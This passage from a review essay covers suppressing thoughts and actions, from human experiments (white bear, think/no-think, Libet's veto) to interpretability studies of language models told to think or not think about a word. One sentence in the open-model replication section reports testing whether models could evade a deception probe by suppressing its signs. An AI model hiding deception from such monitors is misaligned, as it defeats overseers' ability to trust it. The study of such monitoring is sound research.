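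Experimenters also question people after each practice round, while they can still correct misunderstandings. According to Nardo and Anderson, a surprising number believe they are allowed to quickly check that they still know the word before suppressing it. Others look slightly to one side of the reminder or stare at the gaps between its letters. Avoiding the reminder in this way keeps the word from coming to mind only because nothing prompts it, so there is nothing to suppress. Eye-tracking can catch some of these cases.

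After the final test, a questionnaire asks whether people ever deliberately thought of the forbidden words. Nardo and Anderson exclude anyone who scores five or more points. This matters because, among over 500 participants, those who admitted to more rehearsal forgot less, and some showed the reverse effect. The questionnaire is still an imperfect check, because it relies on self-report and people answer it after finding out how many of the words they can recall. Excluding people who rehearsed also tends to make the average effect larger, although well-trained experimenters usually need to exclude only one or two people in thirty.

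The substitution experiment had a better check on whether people had done what they said. Those who said they had been thinking of substitutes such as "snorkel" later recalled nearly all of them, while the direct suppression group recalled far fewer.

Forgetting on a later test is harder to fake than a report such as "it never came to mind". To fake it, participants would have to guess the hypothesis, remember which words had been red and withhold some of the words paired with them, even when correct answers earned money. If the test used a new reminder, such as "insect – r", they would also have to recognise that the answer had been paired with a red word.

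*The impact of retrieval suppression on conceptual implicit memory* (Taubenfeld, Anderson and Levy, 2018) reports a test that is even harder to fake. After the no-think phase, 40 students answered questions such as "Is fig a kind of vehicle?" as fast as they could. People normally answer faster when they have recently studied the word they are asked about, but this advantage disappeared for words the students had suppressed. The task did not require them to recall the earlier pairs, and to fake the result they would have had to slow down by a fraction of a second on the right words. However, Taubenfeld and colleagues mention another team that found no such effect on indirect tests of how words look.

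### How well the forgetting replicates

The first prominent challenge came in 2006 from Bulevich, Roediger and colleagues. *Failures to find suppression of episodic memories in the think/no-think paradigm* reported three experiments that tried and failed to reproduce the 2001 result. Anderson's group often attributes such failures to poor instructions or to participants who didn't follow them. That explanation is less convincing here, because Bulevich and colleagues used questionnaires supplied by Anderson and a colleague in two of the experiments.

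More than a hundred think/no-think studies had been published by 2024, and Nardo and Anderson count about a dozen of them as failed replications. They also report a meta-analysis by Stramaccia and colleagues of 96 effects from 25 studies. Among healthy people told to use direct suppression, the average effect was *d* = 0.66, about two thirds of a standard deviation. For people with psychological disorders, or with high scores on related traits such as anxiety, it was 0.17. Niczyporuk adds that the effect in this second group was not statistically significant, and she describes the effect in healthy people in general as small to moderate.

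The estimate of 0.66 could be somewhat too high. Niczyporuk notes that the results from healthy people showed some of the lopsidedness expected when small, unsuccessful studies go unpublished, although a formal test did not confirm it. Nardo and Anderson used the estimate to calculate that a new study needs 21 participants for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. If the true effect were half as large, a study would need about 75, and many existing studies would be too small.

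Researchers' choices during analysis add further uncertainty. The Swedish team counted only the pairs people had learned. Castiglione and colleagues had planned to analyse their data both with and without this restriction, but then judged it too conservative, because people later recalled over half of the words it excluded. Both decisions are defensible, but when the difference is about one word per person, such choices can determine whether a result is significant. A multiverse analysis addresses this by running every reasonable combination of choices and reporting how many produce the effect.

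A registered online replication found almost no effect (*d* of 0.06 or less). Largely the same team then found clear forgetting with the identical procedure in a laboratory. The online setting can't fully explain the difference, because another group has found the effect online. A much larger replication, with about 4,000 people in 21 countries, was still under way when Niczyporuk wrote in December 2025. Its organising committee includes both supporters and sceptics, which is particularly valuable because Michael Anderson has co-written much of the supporting research, including the button-press, EEG and word-category experiments.

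For now, it is reasonable to think that the forgetting is real, that it affects few words, and that it depends on how the experimenter runs the session. It may also be short-lived. In the studies that Anderson and Hanslmayr reviewed, it lasted at least a day but showed signs of fading within a week. Nair and Reddy (2026), in *Tracing memory suppression and transformation*, still list inhibitory control only as the "presumed mechanism" of the forgetting.

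### Why the white bear experiments point the other way

In both the white bear and think/no-think experiments, people usually succeed to some extent while they are trying to suppress something. The findings therefore agree more than they seem to, although the white bear experiments became famous for showing that suppression backfires and the think/no-think experiments seem to show that it works. Niczyporuk also reports that people with more intrusions in one task tend to have more in the other, at least during practice.

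The two research traditions disagree about what happens after suppression. One finds that the suppressed thought rebounds, while think/no-think experiments find that the suppressed memory is more likely to be forgotten. The contradiction may be smaller than it seems, partly because the rebound is unreliable and the forgetting has been found more consistently.

The tasks also differ in ways that could produce different after-effects. Someone in a white bear experiment tries to suppress a single thought for several minutes, while the effort in a no-think trial lasts three seconds before a new word appears. Only the white bear instruction names its target, which Anderson objected to. A prompt for a language model could avoid naming the target by giving only a cue.

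The final measurements also differ. A rebound means people think of the bear more *often*, which depends partly on whether they feel like thinking about it. The memory test measures whether they *can* produce "roach" when they try. Someone could find a memory slightly harder to retrieve and still return to it more often, because the experiment has made it interesting.

Ironic process theory conflicts more directly with the forgetting, since it implies that a forbidden thought becomes easier to bring to mind. In the word-category experiment, suppressed words lost the advantage that recent study normally gives. Timing may explain the difference, because most of the indirect evidence from white bear studies was measured while people were still suppressing, whereas Taubenfeld and colleagues measured afterwards. A forbidden word could be unusually accessible during suppression and less accessible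 afterwards. Testing this would require giving the same people the same speeded questions during and after suppression.

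## Experiments on deciding to stop without an order

In the white bear and think/no-think experiments, an experimenter told people what to keep out of mind. Experiments in which people decide for themselves whether to stop have mostly studied movements, because muscle activity is easy to measure. These experiments build on work by the physiologist Benjamin Libet, who in the 1980s asked people to flick a wrist whenever they felt like it.

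*Do We Have Free Will?* (Libet, 1999) describes EEG recordings in which a slow electrical change, the readiness potential, builds up before a voluntary movement. To find out when people first felt the wish to move, Libet had them watch a dot of light that circled a clock face every 2.56 seconds. After each flick of the wrist, they reported where the dot had been when they felt the wish. On average, the readiness potential began 550 milliseconds before the muscle became active, but people dated the wish to only 200 milliseconds before. They also dated a weak pulse on the skin about 50 milliseconds too early, so Libet corrected the time of the wish to about 150 milliseconds before the muscle became active.

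Libet concluded that the brain starts preparing a movement before the person knows that they want to make it. He thought that consciousness could still block the movement, though not in the last 50 milliseconds, when the motor cortex is already activating the nerve cells in the spinal cord. That leaves about a tenth of a second for what he called the veto.

Some of Libet's participants reported having felt an urge to move and suppressed it. He had no brain recordings of these cases, because muscle activity triggered the recording and there was none. *Predict or classify* criticises later experiments for a similar omission, since analyses that line up brain activity with a button press leave out every press that someone cancelled. Libet did record people who prepared to move at a set time and then cancelled 100 to 200 milliseconds before it. A large readiness potential preceded the cancellation,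 which suggests that they really had been preparing. But Reimer (2022) points out in *What does it mean to inhibit an Action?* that Libet had instructed them to veto the movement, so the only vetoes he recorded were ordered ones.

### Choosing whether to press a key

In *To do or not to do*, Brass and Haggard (2007) tried to record people's own decisions to stop an action in a brain scanner. *EEG activations during intentional inhibition of voluntary action*, a follow-up experiment, describes their method. People decided when to press a key, but on some trials of their choosing they had to cancel the press at the last possible moment. They cancelled 45.5 per cent of the presses. They also used Libet's clock to report when they had felt the urge to press, even if they had then cancelled, so the researchers knew which moment to examine in the scans.

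The dorsal fronto-median cortex, an area near the midline of the frontal lobes, was more active when people prepared a press and then cancelled it than when they completed one. Filevich and Kühn (2012) report in *Intentional inhibition in human action* that activity linked to cancelling was also related to how often each person cancelled.

This is closer to a self-chosen veto, but the instructions still required people to cancel sometimes. People may also have decided at the start of a trial not to press, leaving no prepared movement to stop. The reported urge is evidence against this, but it is only a self-report. fMRI is also too slow to show whether the extra activity came before the cancellation or after it, perhaps from frustration at not finishing.

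A later experiment gave people a stronger reason to act. They watched a marble roll down a slope and could press a key to stop it, which spared them an unpleasant sound. On some trials they were told whether to press, and on others they could choose. When people chose not to press, there was again more activity in the fronto-median cortex, close to the area that Brass and Haggard had found.

Filevich and Kühn argue that stopping without an order has its own mechanism in the brain. They pooled seven studies of "intentional inhibition" and compared them with 21 stop-signal studies, in which people cancel a response when a signal appears. The stop-signal studies mainly showed activity at the sides of the frontal lobes and in a midline area further back. Neither region overlapped with the fronto-median area linked to intentional inhibition.

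Only three of the seven studies let people choose whether to stop, which makes the comparison less clear. In three others, people were told to resist blinking, cigarette cravings or thoughts of a white bear. The remaining study examined how people hold back a response while waiting for a signal. Filevich and Kühn include such studies because the instruction came well before people had to stop. By that standard, even Wegner's students, who were told not to think of a white bear, count as deciding for themselves to stop.

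Later studies also make a single "veto area" less likely. *The What, the When, and the Whether of Intentional Action*, a review of brain imaging studies, reports that choosing to refrain in newer tasks also involves parietal areas, the sides of the prefrontal cortex and the midline area further back. *Restricting Temptations* describes an experiment with higher stakes, in which people waited for a larger reward while a smaller one remained available. Resisting the smaller reward involved parietal areas and the sides of the frontal lobes more than waiting without that temptation did. Self-chosen and signalled stopping may therefore rely on more of the same brain areas than the 2012 comparison suggests.

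### The point of no return

In 2016, Schultze-Kraft and colleagues tested how late people can cancel a movement they have decided to make. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, a review from the same research group, describes the experiment as a duel between a person and a computer. Ten people could press a button on the floor with one foot whenever they liked. They won a point if they pressed while a light was green and lost one if they pressed after it turned red.

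At first, the light turned red at random times. The researchers used EEG data from this stage to train a program to recognise when someone was about to move. The program then monitored each person's brain activity and turned the light red when it predicted a press. People managed to press before the light turned red in about two thirds of trials during the random stage, but in only about one third once the program was predicting their presses.

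When the light changed more than about 200 milliseconds before the muscle became active, people almost never moved. When it changed later, they could not avoid starting to move, but they sometimes stopped before reaching the button. The review calls this limit the "point of no return".

If someone stays still after a red light, the program may have wrongly predicted a press. To check, the researchers left the light green in 40 per cent of trials and recorded when the program predicted a movement. Many of these predictions came more than 200 milliseconds before an actual press, so the program could detect some movements that early. A second EEG sign of preparation also appeared when the program turned the light red and people stayed still, but not when the light changed at random. So at least some of the people who stayed still had probably been about to move.

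The readiness potential can begin more than a second before a movement, so its onset doesn't commit a person to moving. The exact limit for stopping is less certain and probably varies from one movement to the next. *Probing for Intentions* cites another experiment that put it at 130 milliseconds.

The 200-millisecond limit in the duel includes the time people needed to see the red light and react to it. A decision to stop that starts in the person's own mind would not need that step, so its deadline could be later. This difference matters for Libet's view that people can still stop after noticing the wish to move. If they first notice the wish 150 milliseconds before moving, a 200-millisecond limit would mean they notice it too late to stop.

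The duel also can't show that people can decide to stop, because, as Reimer stresses, they were responding to a computer's signal, the red light, and not stopping spontaneously. Filevich and Kühn usefully classify such cases by what starts a movement and what stops it. The everyday examples in the table are theirs.

| What starts the movement | What stops it | Everyday example | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
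| Outside signal | Outside signal | Driving towards a green light that turns red | Stop-signal task |
| Outside signal | Own decision | Resisting another biscuit | Marble task |
| Own decision | Outside signal | Dropping a shady plan because someone is watching | Duel with the computer |
| Own decision | Own decision | Deciding at the last moment not to send an angry email | Key press that people choose to cancel |

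### The "no free won't" objection

Libet saw that his own findings cast doubt on the veto. If unconscious brain activity comes before the wish to move, it may also come before the decision to stop. The psychologist Max Velmans replied that such a decision could still be the person's own free choice. Libet disagreed, because the person would become aware of the choice only after it was made. He compared this to an epileptic seizure, since we don't hold people responsible for what they do during one.

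Libet proposed instead that the veto is a control function, which may not need the unconscious preparation that awareness of a wish does. He accepted that unconscious processes might supply the factors behind a veto, but thought they might not determine the decision itself. He had little evidence for this, and argued mainly that no theory of mind and brain ruled it out and no experiment had contradicted it.

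Filevich, Kühn and Haggard (2013), in *There Is No Free Won't*, looked for such evidence in EEG recordings from 13 people. In each trial, a coloured circle told people to press a key at once, to press it after the shortest possible delay, or to choose between the two. The researchers studied delays because a delayed press, unlike a cancelled one, has a measurable response time. The instruction to press at once was the most common, and people earned money for obeying it quickly. This encouraged them to prepare to press, so that delaying would take some restraint.

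Before the circle appeared, the EEG showed a slow wave of the kind that builds up when people expect a signal. On average, this wave was stronger before people chose to press at once than before they chose to delay. This difference did not appear when the circle dictated the response. Filevich and colleagues concluded that random fluctuations in brain activity may partly cause the decision to hold back.

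The evidence for this is weak. The researchers divided the last 150 milliseconds before the circle into three equal periods. When they compared the two free choices directly, they found a significant difference in only one period (*p* = 0.024), and they didn't correct for multiple tests. They also inferred people's choices from how quickly they pressed, counting the slower half of each person's free presses as delays. They argue that the gap of around 600 milliseconds between fast and slow presses was too large to come from lapses of attention. But response times fell into two separate groups less clearly when people chose for themselves than when the circle told them what to do, so some of the supposed delays may just have been slow presses.

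### Whether a veto can have causes

If a larger study confirmed the result, that would count against Libet's idea of a conscious decision that earlier brain activity does not determine, but it would not show that people cannot stop. Reimer compares the person in Libet's picture to a driver who sits inside the body and can only brake. Anyone who thinks that decisions are brain processes should expect earlier brain activity to help cause them.

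People with anarchic hand syndrome, which can follow damage to the frontal lobes, cannot veto some movements of the affected hand. Filevich and Kühn describe a patient whose right hand picked up a steaming cup of tea and brought it to her mouth just after she had said she would let it cool. She knew what the hand was doing and wanted it to stop, but had to use her left hand to put the cup down. Most people could simply have stopped, and that difference in ability is real even if earlier brain activity causes what happens in both cases.

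The objection defeats Libet's version of the veto but not Metzinger's, because Metzinger's definition of mental autonomy does not require the decision to be uncaused.

What causes someone to stop or delay an action still matters. Someone who holds back an angry email because it could get them fired is exercising self-control, but a key press that comes half a second later because of a random fluctuation tells us little about self-control. Filevich and Kühn note that in most free-choice experiments almost nothing depends on the choice. Filevich and colleagues accept that earlier brain activity may matter much less when people have a strong reason to choose one option, and *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* cites experiments suggesting that the readiness potential is absent before more deliberate choices. A better test of the veto would therefore give people a reason to stop on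 some trials and check whether they stop more often on those.

### From movements to thoughts

Filevich and Kühn assume that people may inhibit thoughts, cravings and emotions in the same way as they inhibit actions. They cite theories that thinking depends on language and speech, and evidence that words about actions engage motor areas of the brain. A craving for a cigarette also has something in common with the act of taking one. These arguments are more persuasive for cravings and inner speech than for a mental picture of a white bear.

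The experiment closest to testing a self-chosen mental veto was by Kühn and colleagues, and was still unpublished when Filevich and Kühn described it. People looked at unpleasant pictures and felt or suppressed the emotion for several seconds, either by their own choice or as instructed. The brain areas involved were much like those in the movement studies. The fronto-median cortex seemed to influence a movement-planning area more when people chose to suppress the emotion than when they were told to.

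This was the only one of the seven pooled studies that let people choose whether to suppress a mental state, so there is little direct evidence. Metzinger still names the fronto-median cortex as a possible brain basis for the mental veto. The three imaging studies he cites were about key presses, marbles and a decision to stop gambling.

The timing results are also hard to apply to thoughts. People can cancel a key press before it happens, but by the time they notice a daydream, they have already had part of it and can only cut it short. None of these experiments establishes a point of no return for doing so.

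Researchers can also distinguish preparing a movement from making it. In *Suppress Me if You Can*, people tried to make their readiness potential as small as possible while still moving, and got feedback after each attempt. The researchers found no evidence that people could shrink it. People can cancel a movement even though they apparently can't control the brain signal that precedes it. A thought has no muscle activity to mark where preparation ends, so researchers need some other sign that the thought was under way and would have continued.

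Mind-wandering seems a good place to look for a self-chosen veto, since people often drift off and return without being told to. But asking people whether their minds are wandering gives them an outside prompt to stop. An experiment could instead pay people more for concentrating at some times than at others, and use a measure that doesn't interrupt them, such as response times on a dull task, to see whether their lapses are shorter when the pay is higher. Even then, an unconscious process might have ended the daydream, as with Metzinger's meditator.

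## Telling language models to think, or not think, about a word

In the aquarium experiment, as in the white bear studies, an experimenter names something and tells the subject to think about it or not to. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic ran the experiment on nine Claude models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1, and describes it in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*.

The prompt gives the model a sentence to write, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly." It then adds either "Think about aquariums while you write the sentence" or "Don't think about aquariums while you write the sentence", and ends with an instruction to write nothing else. Lindsey randomly paired 50 sentences with 50 words, including "bread", "trumpets" and "secrecy".

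Lindsey made the concept vectors with the "Tell me about aquariums" method, averaging across 100 other words such as "desks" and "laughter". Lindsey then measured the cosine similarity between these vectors and the model's activations at every token of the copied sentence, averaged it over the tokens, and repeated this at layers spread evenly through the model. A separate list of unrelated words, such as "islands" and "gasoline", served as the baseline.

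### A worked example

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the concept vector for aquariums is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5. At one token of the sentence, the activation is (2, 1, 2) under "think" and (2, −1, 2) under "don't think". Both activations have length 3.

"think": (2×3 + 1×4 + 2×0) / (3×5) = 10/15 ≈ 0.67

"don't think": (2×3 − 1×4 + 2×0) / (3×5) = 2/15 ≈ 0.13

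An unrelated word with the vector (1, 0, −1) has a similarity of 0 to both activations, because the first and last numbers cancel out. In this example, "don't think" cuts the trace of aquariums to a fifth of its "think" level, but the trace is still stronger than the unrelated word's.

### What the Claude models did

In all nine Claude models, the trace of the word was above the baseline when the model was told to think about it, and weaker when the model was told not to. In most of them, the trace was still above the baseline when the model was told not to think about the word. When Opus 4.1 was told not to think about aquariums, the remaining trace was only slightly above zero.

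Results varied widely across sentences and words. The trace also spiked at particular tokens, and Lindsey saw no obvious pattern in where the spikes fell. The older, less capable models usually had a larger gap between the two instructions. One might have expected the opposite if the gap measured self-control.

The gap alone doesn't show whether "think" raised the trace, "don't think" lowered it, or both. Telling these apart requires a third prompt that either never mentions aquariums or mentions them without saying whether to think about them (the mention baseline).

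Lindsey also tested whether the effect depends on a direct instruction. Some prompts offered an incentive instead, and others mentioned the word in a positive or negative phrase that asked nothing of the model. These are the results for Opus 4.1:

| Positive and negative wording | Gap between the two |
|---|---|
| Think / don't think about aquariums | Clear |
| If you think about aquariums, you will be rewarded / punished | Very similar |
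| If you think about aquariums, I will be happy / sad | Very similar |
| If you think about aquariums, I will donate to charity / to terrorist organisations | Very similar |
| There is such a thing / no such thing as aquariums | Much smaller or absent |
| I often / don't often think about aquariums | Much smaller or absent |
| If *I* think about aquariums while you write, you will be rewarded / punished | Much smaller or absent |

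The last row is the most informative because it has the same reward and punishment as the second row and differs mainly in who does the thinking. So the effect can't come simply from a pleasant or unpleasant word appearing near "aquariums".

The incentive prompts partly fill a gap in the key-press experiments, which ordered people to stop instead of giving them a reason to. But a model trained on human text can easily treat "if you think about aquariums, you will be punished" as an indirect way of saying "don't", and the near-identical results suggest that it did.

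### Silent traces and impulses to speak

The gap between "think" and "don't think" usually appeared in the second half of the layers and shrank towards the end. By the final layer, the trace of the word had fallen back to the baseline in Opus 4 and 4.1 but was still above it in the Claude 3 models.

The model produces its next token from the final layer, so a trace that remains there makes it slightly more likely to output "aquariums". Lindsey compares this to a "motor impulse". A trace that disappears before that layer has practically no effect on the output, and Lindsey calls it "silent".

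Lindsey also gives an explanation for the fading trace that is simpler than restraint. A more capable model may be more certain that the next word is "clock", and the numbers that encode "clock" may mask everything else. A later replication on other models tested this by comparing the layer where the model became confident about the next token with the layer where the trace faded. The model typically became confident first, but the words whose traces faded early were not clearly the ones for which it became confident early, so the explanation remains unproven.

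### Replications on open models

That 2026 replication tested 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine. They ranged from 0.3 to 235 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). All of them represented the word more strongly under "think" than under "don't think", where the trace was close to the baseline, though often slightly above it. The gap showed no clear trend with model size, although each family included only a few models. The instruction to think about a word hardly changed how likely most of the models were to copy the sentence correctly. In a separate test, two of the models could not evade a probe for deception when told to suppress the signs of it.

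The result on copying has an exception at the last token of each sentence, which the main figures leave out. Under "think", models often predicted a comma there instead of a full stop, as if they were about to continue. *Intentional control of internal states in Gemma 3 27B* (2026), a replication, let Google's Gemma 3 27B write its own answers, and 712 of the 2,500 "think" answers did not match the requested sentence exactly. In most of these, the model put the thoughts it was meant to keep silent into the text, for example by adding dust to a sentence about an antique vase.

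Only four of the 2,500 "don't think" answers differed from the requested sentence, and in each case that sentence contained the word the model was told not to think about. Told not to think about bread while writing "Fresh bread was baking in the oven", the model wrote "Warm material was progressing within the heated compartment." The model avoided the word even though the prompt only banned thinking about it, which suggests that it handles "don't think about" in much the same way as "don't mention".

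The Gemma replication added a prompt that never named the word. By cosine similarity, the "don't think" trace was barely above the level for this prompt, and the "think" trace was above that level by at least ten times as much. In this model, "don't think" therefore comes close to the high standard, where the trace is as weak as if the word had never been mentioned.

Cosine similarity may understate the difference between the "think" and "don't think" instructions. Its rise under "think" was small compared with the spread among vectors for unrelated words. The replication also used a natural language autoencoder, a tool trained to describe an activation in ordinary English. When the model was told to think about blood while copying a sentence about a sunset, the description for one token mentioned a "crimson stain". Under "don't think", the description for that token mentioned a grammar lesson.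 Another model then scored from 0 to 100 how clearly each description referred to the concept. Across eight concepts and 16 sentences, the average scores were 54.4 under "think", 1.2 under "don't think" and 0.04 when the prompt didn't name the word.

Lindsey did not find a pattern in the spikes, but the replication found that they tended to come where the concept could have been the next word, as after "They watched the". This fits the earlier worry that a concept vector partly measures how ready the model is to say a word.

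### Imagining an object while describing a picture

Building the concept vector from pictures can reduce that worry. *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) studies vision-language models, which take images as well as text. In a small test, the model wrote a fixed sentence, "This is a photo of a" followed by the name of the object in the image. The prompt included an instruction to imagine a different object, an instruction not to think about that object, or no mention of it.

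The team measured the different object with two vectors. The text vector came from the usual "Tell me about" method. The visual vector came from the model's activations as it processed a picture of the object, so it did not depend on the model being about to talk.

| Vector | Layers | Concepts with a stronger trace under "imagine" than under "do not think" |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 37–61 | 95–99% |
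| Visual | 37–53 | 85–93% |
| Unrelated concept | Same comparisons | 35–59% |

If the instructions made no difference, the figure would be about 50 per cent, which is roughly the result for unrelated concepts. The visual result makes it less likely that a readiness to speak explains the whole effect, but doesn't rule it out, because text and visual vectors grow more alike in later layers. At layer 53, an object's visual vector was closest to the text vector for the same object in 67 per cent of cases. The percentages comparing the instructions measure how often "imagine" came out ahead, not by how much.

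### Tests on later models

The largest test so far, *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 2026), covers 25 open-weight models released between 2024 and 2026, with 4 to 744 billion parameters. It used 50 sentences and ten concrete words, and compared each instruction with a prompt that only asked for the sentence.

They measured projection instead of cosine similarity. Projection is the cosine multiplied by the length of the activation, so it also depends on the activation's size. In the worked example, the projections are 3 × 0.67 = 2 under "think" and 3 × 0.13 = 0.4 under "don't think". Halving the "don't think" activation to (1, −0.5, 1) would leave its cosine at 0.13 but reduce its projection to 0.2.

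To compare models, the team divided each change in projection by the amount that the projection normally varied from sentence to sentence:

*d′* = (average with the instruction − average without it) / standard deviation without it

The table gives results for six of the models, each at the layer where the effect was largest. A positive number in the third column means the trace was lower with "do not think" than with no instruction. The fourth column shows how well the trace followed requests to think at intensity 1, 2, 3 or 4 "out of 4", where 1.00 is a perfect ordering.

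| Model | Rise under "think" (*d′*) | Fall under "do not think" (*d′*) | Intensity ordering | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.96 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.538 |
| GLM 4.6V 106B | 16.06 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.472 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.08 | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.351 |
| GLM 5.2 744B | 7.11 | −0.13 | 0.50 | 0.271 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.38 | 1.45 | 0.70 | 0.249 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.072 |

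The rise of six standard deviations in Gemma 3 27B does not necessarily contradict the small effect in the other replication, because the two are measured on different scales. Kowalski and colleagues compare the rise with the variation between sentences for one word, which is small, while the other replication compares it with the variation between different words, which is large.

The falls are mostly near zero, and picking the best layer slightly exaggerates them. The benchmark's overall score treats a fall of zero as no better than chance. That seems too harsh, since a model has followed the instruction if it returns the word to the level it would have had without any mention.

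However, whether the later layers of Gemma 3 27B returned fully to their no-instruction baseline under "do not think" depends on the measure. The cosine stayed above baseline, while the projection came closer to it, partly because the activations became shorter.

Models could also follow instructions about timing to some extent. When told to think of the word only at the beginning, middle or end of the sentence, they strengthened the trace in the right part of the sentence, most reliably at the end. No model could confine the trace to a particular layer. It isn't clear why a model should be able to, since people can't choose which part of the cortex to think with either.

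The overall score, which combines these abilities, did not rise with model size. *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs*, the team's own summary, reports that the newest model scored lowest in five of the seven families. The team suspects that newer models may do their "thinking" in a form that these measurements miss, but newer models may also just concentrate more fully on copying the sentence. The smaller gaps Lindsey found in newer Claude models fit either explanation.

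Kowalski and colleagues also followed two Olmo models through training. The score was between 0.09 and 0.23 early on and rose to about 0.38 in the base model. Post-training raised it only to 0.42 in one model and 0.40 in the other. Most of the ability was present before post-training, although nobody had trained for it.

Finally, the team replaced the copying task with algebra problems, which is a little like adding cognitive load in a white bear experiment. As the problems became harder, Gemma 3 27B's accuracy fell from 96 to 11 per cent. The trace of the word it had to think about weakened slightly, and at the hardest level the team could no longer distinguish it from zero. Thinking about the word didn't make the answers worse. The team tested only the instruction to think about a word, so the results can't show whether load makes suppression backfire in a model.

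### The attention-tagging explanation

Lindsey proposes a fairly simple mechanism for this. As a model writes each token, its attention heads (small units that copy information from earlier tokens) draw on the prompt. Some heads copy rather indiscriminately, so a little information about "aquariums" reaches every later token whatever the instruction. The instruction may then attach a kind of tag marking this material as worth attending to or not, which leads the heads to copy more or less of it.

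An attention head calculates how much to copy from each earlier token by comparing a list of numbers from the current token, called the query, with a list from the earlier token, called the key. Each comparison gives a match score, *s*, and an earlier token's share of attention is *e*^*s* divided by the sum of *e*^*s* over all the tokens. If there are ten tokens and every score is 0, "aquariums" receives a tenth of the attention. If a "think" tag raises its score to 2, its share becomes 7.39/(7.39 + 9), or 45 per cent. If a "don't think" tag lowers the score to −3, the share falls to about half a per cent.

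The share can become very small but never reaches zero, so the mechanism could produce both the leftover trace in most Claude models and the almost complete return to baseline in Gemma. It would also explain why incentives work like instructions, if both set the same tag. Lindsey suspects that models developed the mechanism for requests to *talk* about a topic, and Gemma's odd sentence about warm material in a heated compartment fits that idea.

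The people who tested the 14 open-weight models argue that the effect is unlikely to involve any monitoring of the model's own thoughts, because it appears even in models with fewer than a billion parameters. This makes a simple mechanism more plausible, but it doesn't single out tagging. Confirming the account would require looking at the attention heads themselves:

- Some heads should attend more to "aquariums", or to later prompt tokens that have already absorbed it, under "think" than under "don't think".
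- Blocking that attention should remove most of the difference between the instructions.
- Moving only the keys from a "think" run into a "don't think" run should bring the trace back, even though the information available for copying stays the same.
- A tag found with one set of words should work for new words, for incentives, and for ordinary requests to write about a topic.

If the difference survived when researchers blocked all those routes, the explanation would be wrong or at least incomplete.

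A reader commenting on *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs* raised a problem that would remain even if tagging were confirmed. To obey "don't think about bread", a model may need to keep something like "avoid bread" in its activations, and that representation could point in a different direction from the ordinary vector for bread. A low reading would then show only that the model wasn't representing bread as a topic. The team replied that representing the task this way is within the spirit of what they want to measure. The commenter answered that "control" is then a strong word for different prompts producing different internal states.

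Researchers could test this objection by training a classifier on "don't think" trials alone to identify the word the prompt had banned, much as Koenig-Robert and Pearson's algorithm distinguished suppressed broccoli from suppressed apples. If the classifier succeeded where the ordinary concept vector showed nothing, the activations would still represent the word in another form. The English descriptions of Gemma's activations are some evidence against that possibility, since they rarely referred to the banned word under "don't think", but the tool may be bad at describing a thought that a model is suppressing.

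## Reading a model's unspoken words under different instructions

A concept vector can measure how strongly a model represents a concept the researcher has chosen, such as aquariums, but it can't show what else the model represents while it tries to follow an instruction. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026 by Wes Gurnee, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a method that gives a ranked list of words for any activation. The paper also compares different ways of bringing up a concept in a prompt. One of these, the mention baseline, names the concept without giving any instruction about it.

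### How the J-lens works

The method is called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of numbers that records how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. Here the input is *h*, an activation in one of the model's layers, and the output is *z*, the activation at the end of the model, from which it predicts the next token. A small change to *h* at one token affects *z* at that token and, through attention, at later ones. Gurnee and colleagues calculated these effects for a thousand passages of text and averaged them:

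*J* = E[∂*z*(*t′*) / ∂*h*(*t*)], for *t′* ≥ *t*

The E stands for the average over all the passages, over every token *t* where *h* might change, and over every token *t′* where the effect might appear. Each layer has its own *J*. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by *J* and treat the result as if it had come from the end of the model:

readout = softmax(*W* · norm(*J* · *h*))

*W* is the model's own matrix for turning a final activation into a score for every token. The "norm" step rescales the numbers, and softmax converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. The words with the largest shares are the ones the activation most disposes the model to say, on average.

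Averaging across texts removes effects specific to one of them. Suppose a small push in one direction raises the score of "basketball" by 3 in a sports report, 2 in a biography and 1 in a recipe, for an average of 2. A push in another direction raises it by 9 in the sports report but lowers it by 5 and 4 in the other two, so the average is 0. The first direction makes the model more likely to say "basketball" in general, while the second does so only in the sports report.

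The average also includes effects on later tokens, so the list isn't limited to the next word. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, illustrates this in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it immediately looks up basketball, although "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word.

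An older method, the logit lens, leaves out *J* and applies *W* directly, as if the remaining layers did nothing. *J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, compares it with the J-lens on a small Gemma model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26, while the J-lens showed "spiders" at layer 21 and at the top of the list from layer 22 to layer 24. The word isn't in the prompt and would be a poor next word, but the model needs the idea to continue the sentence.

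The J-lens covers only single tokens, so "Golden Gate Bridge" can appear only in pieces. Its lists are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and in the last few layers they switch to showing the model's predicted next token. Patrick Butlin and colleagues, who also contributed to the external commentary, point out that a model may have useful concepts that match no token at all. A word's absence from the list is therefore weaker evidence than its presence.

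### What the J-space is

The J-lens gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction, called a J-lens vector. There are more of these vectors than numbers in an activation, so some mixture of them could reproduce practically any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that can be made by adding positive amounts of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25.

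To see what the restriction does, suppose activations have only two numbers, the vocabulary has three words with the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the limit is one vector at a time. The J-space is then three rays starting from zero, not the whole plane. The activation (3, 1) isn't on any of them. Its J-space component is the nearest point that is, (3, 0) on the first word's ray, and the remaining (0, 1) is left out of it.

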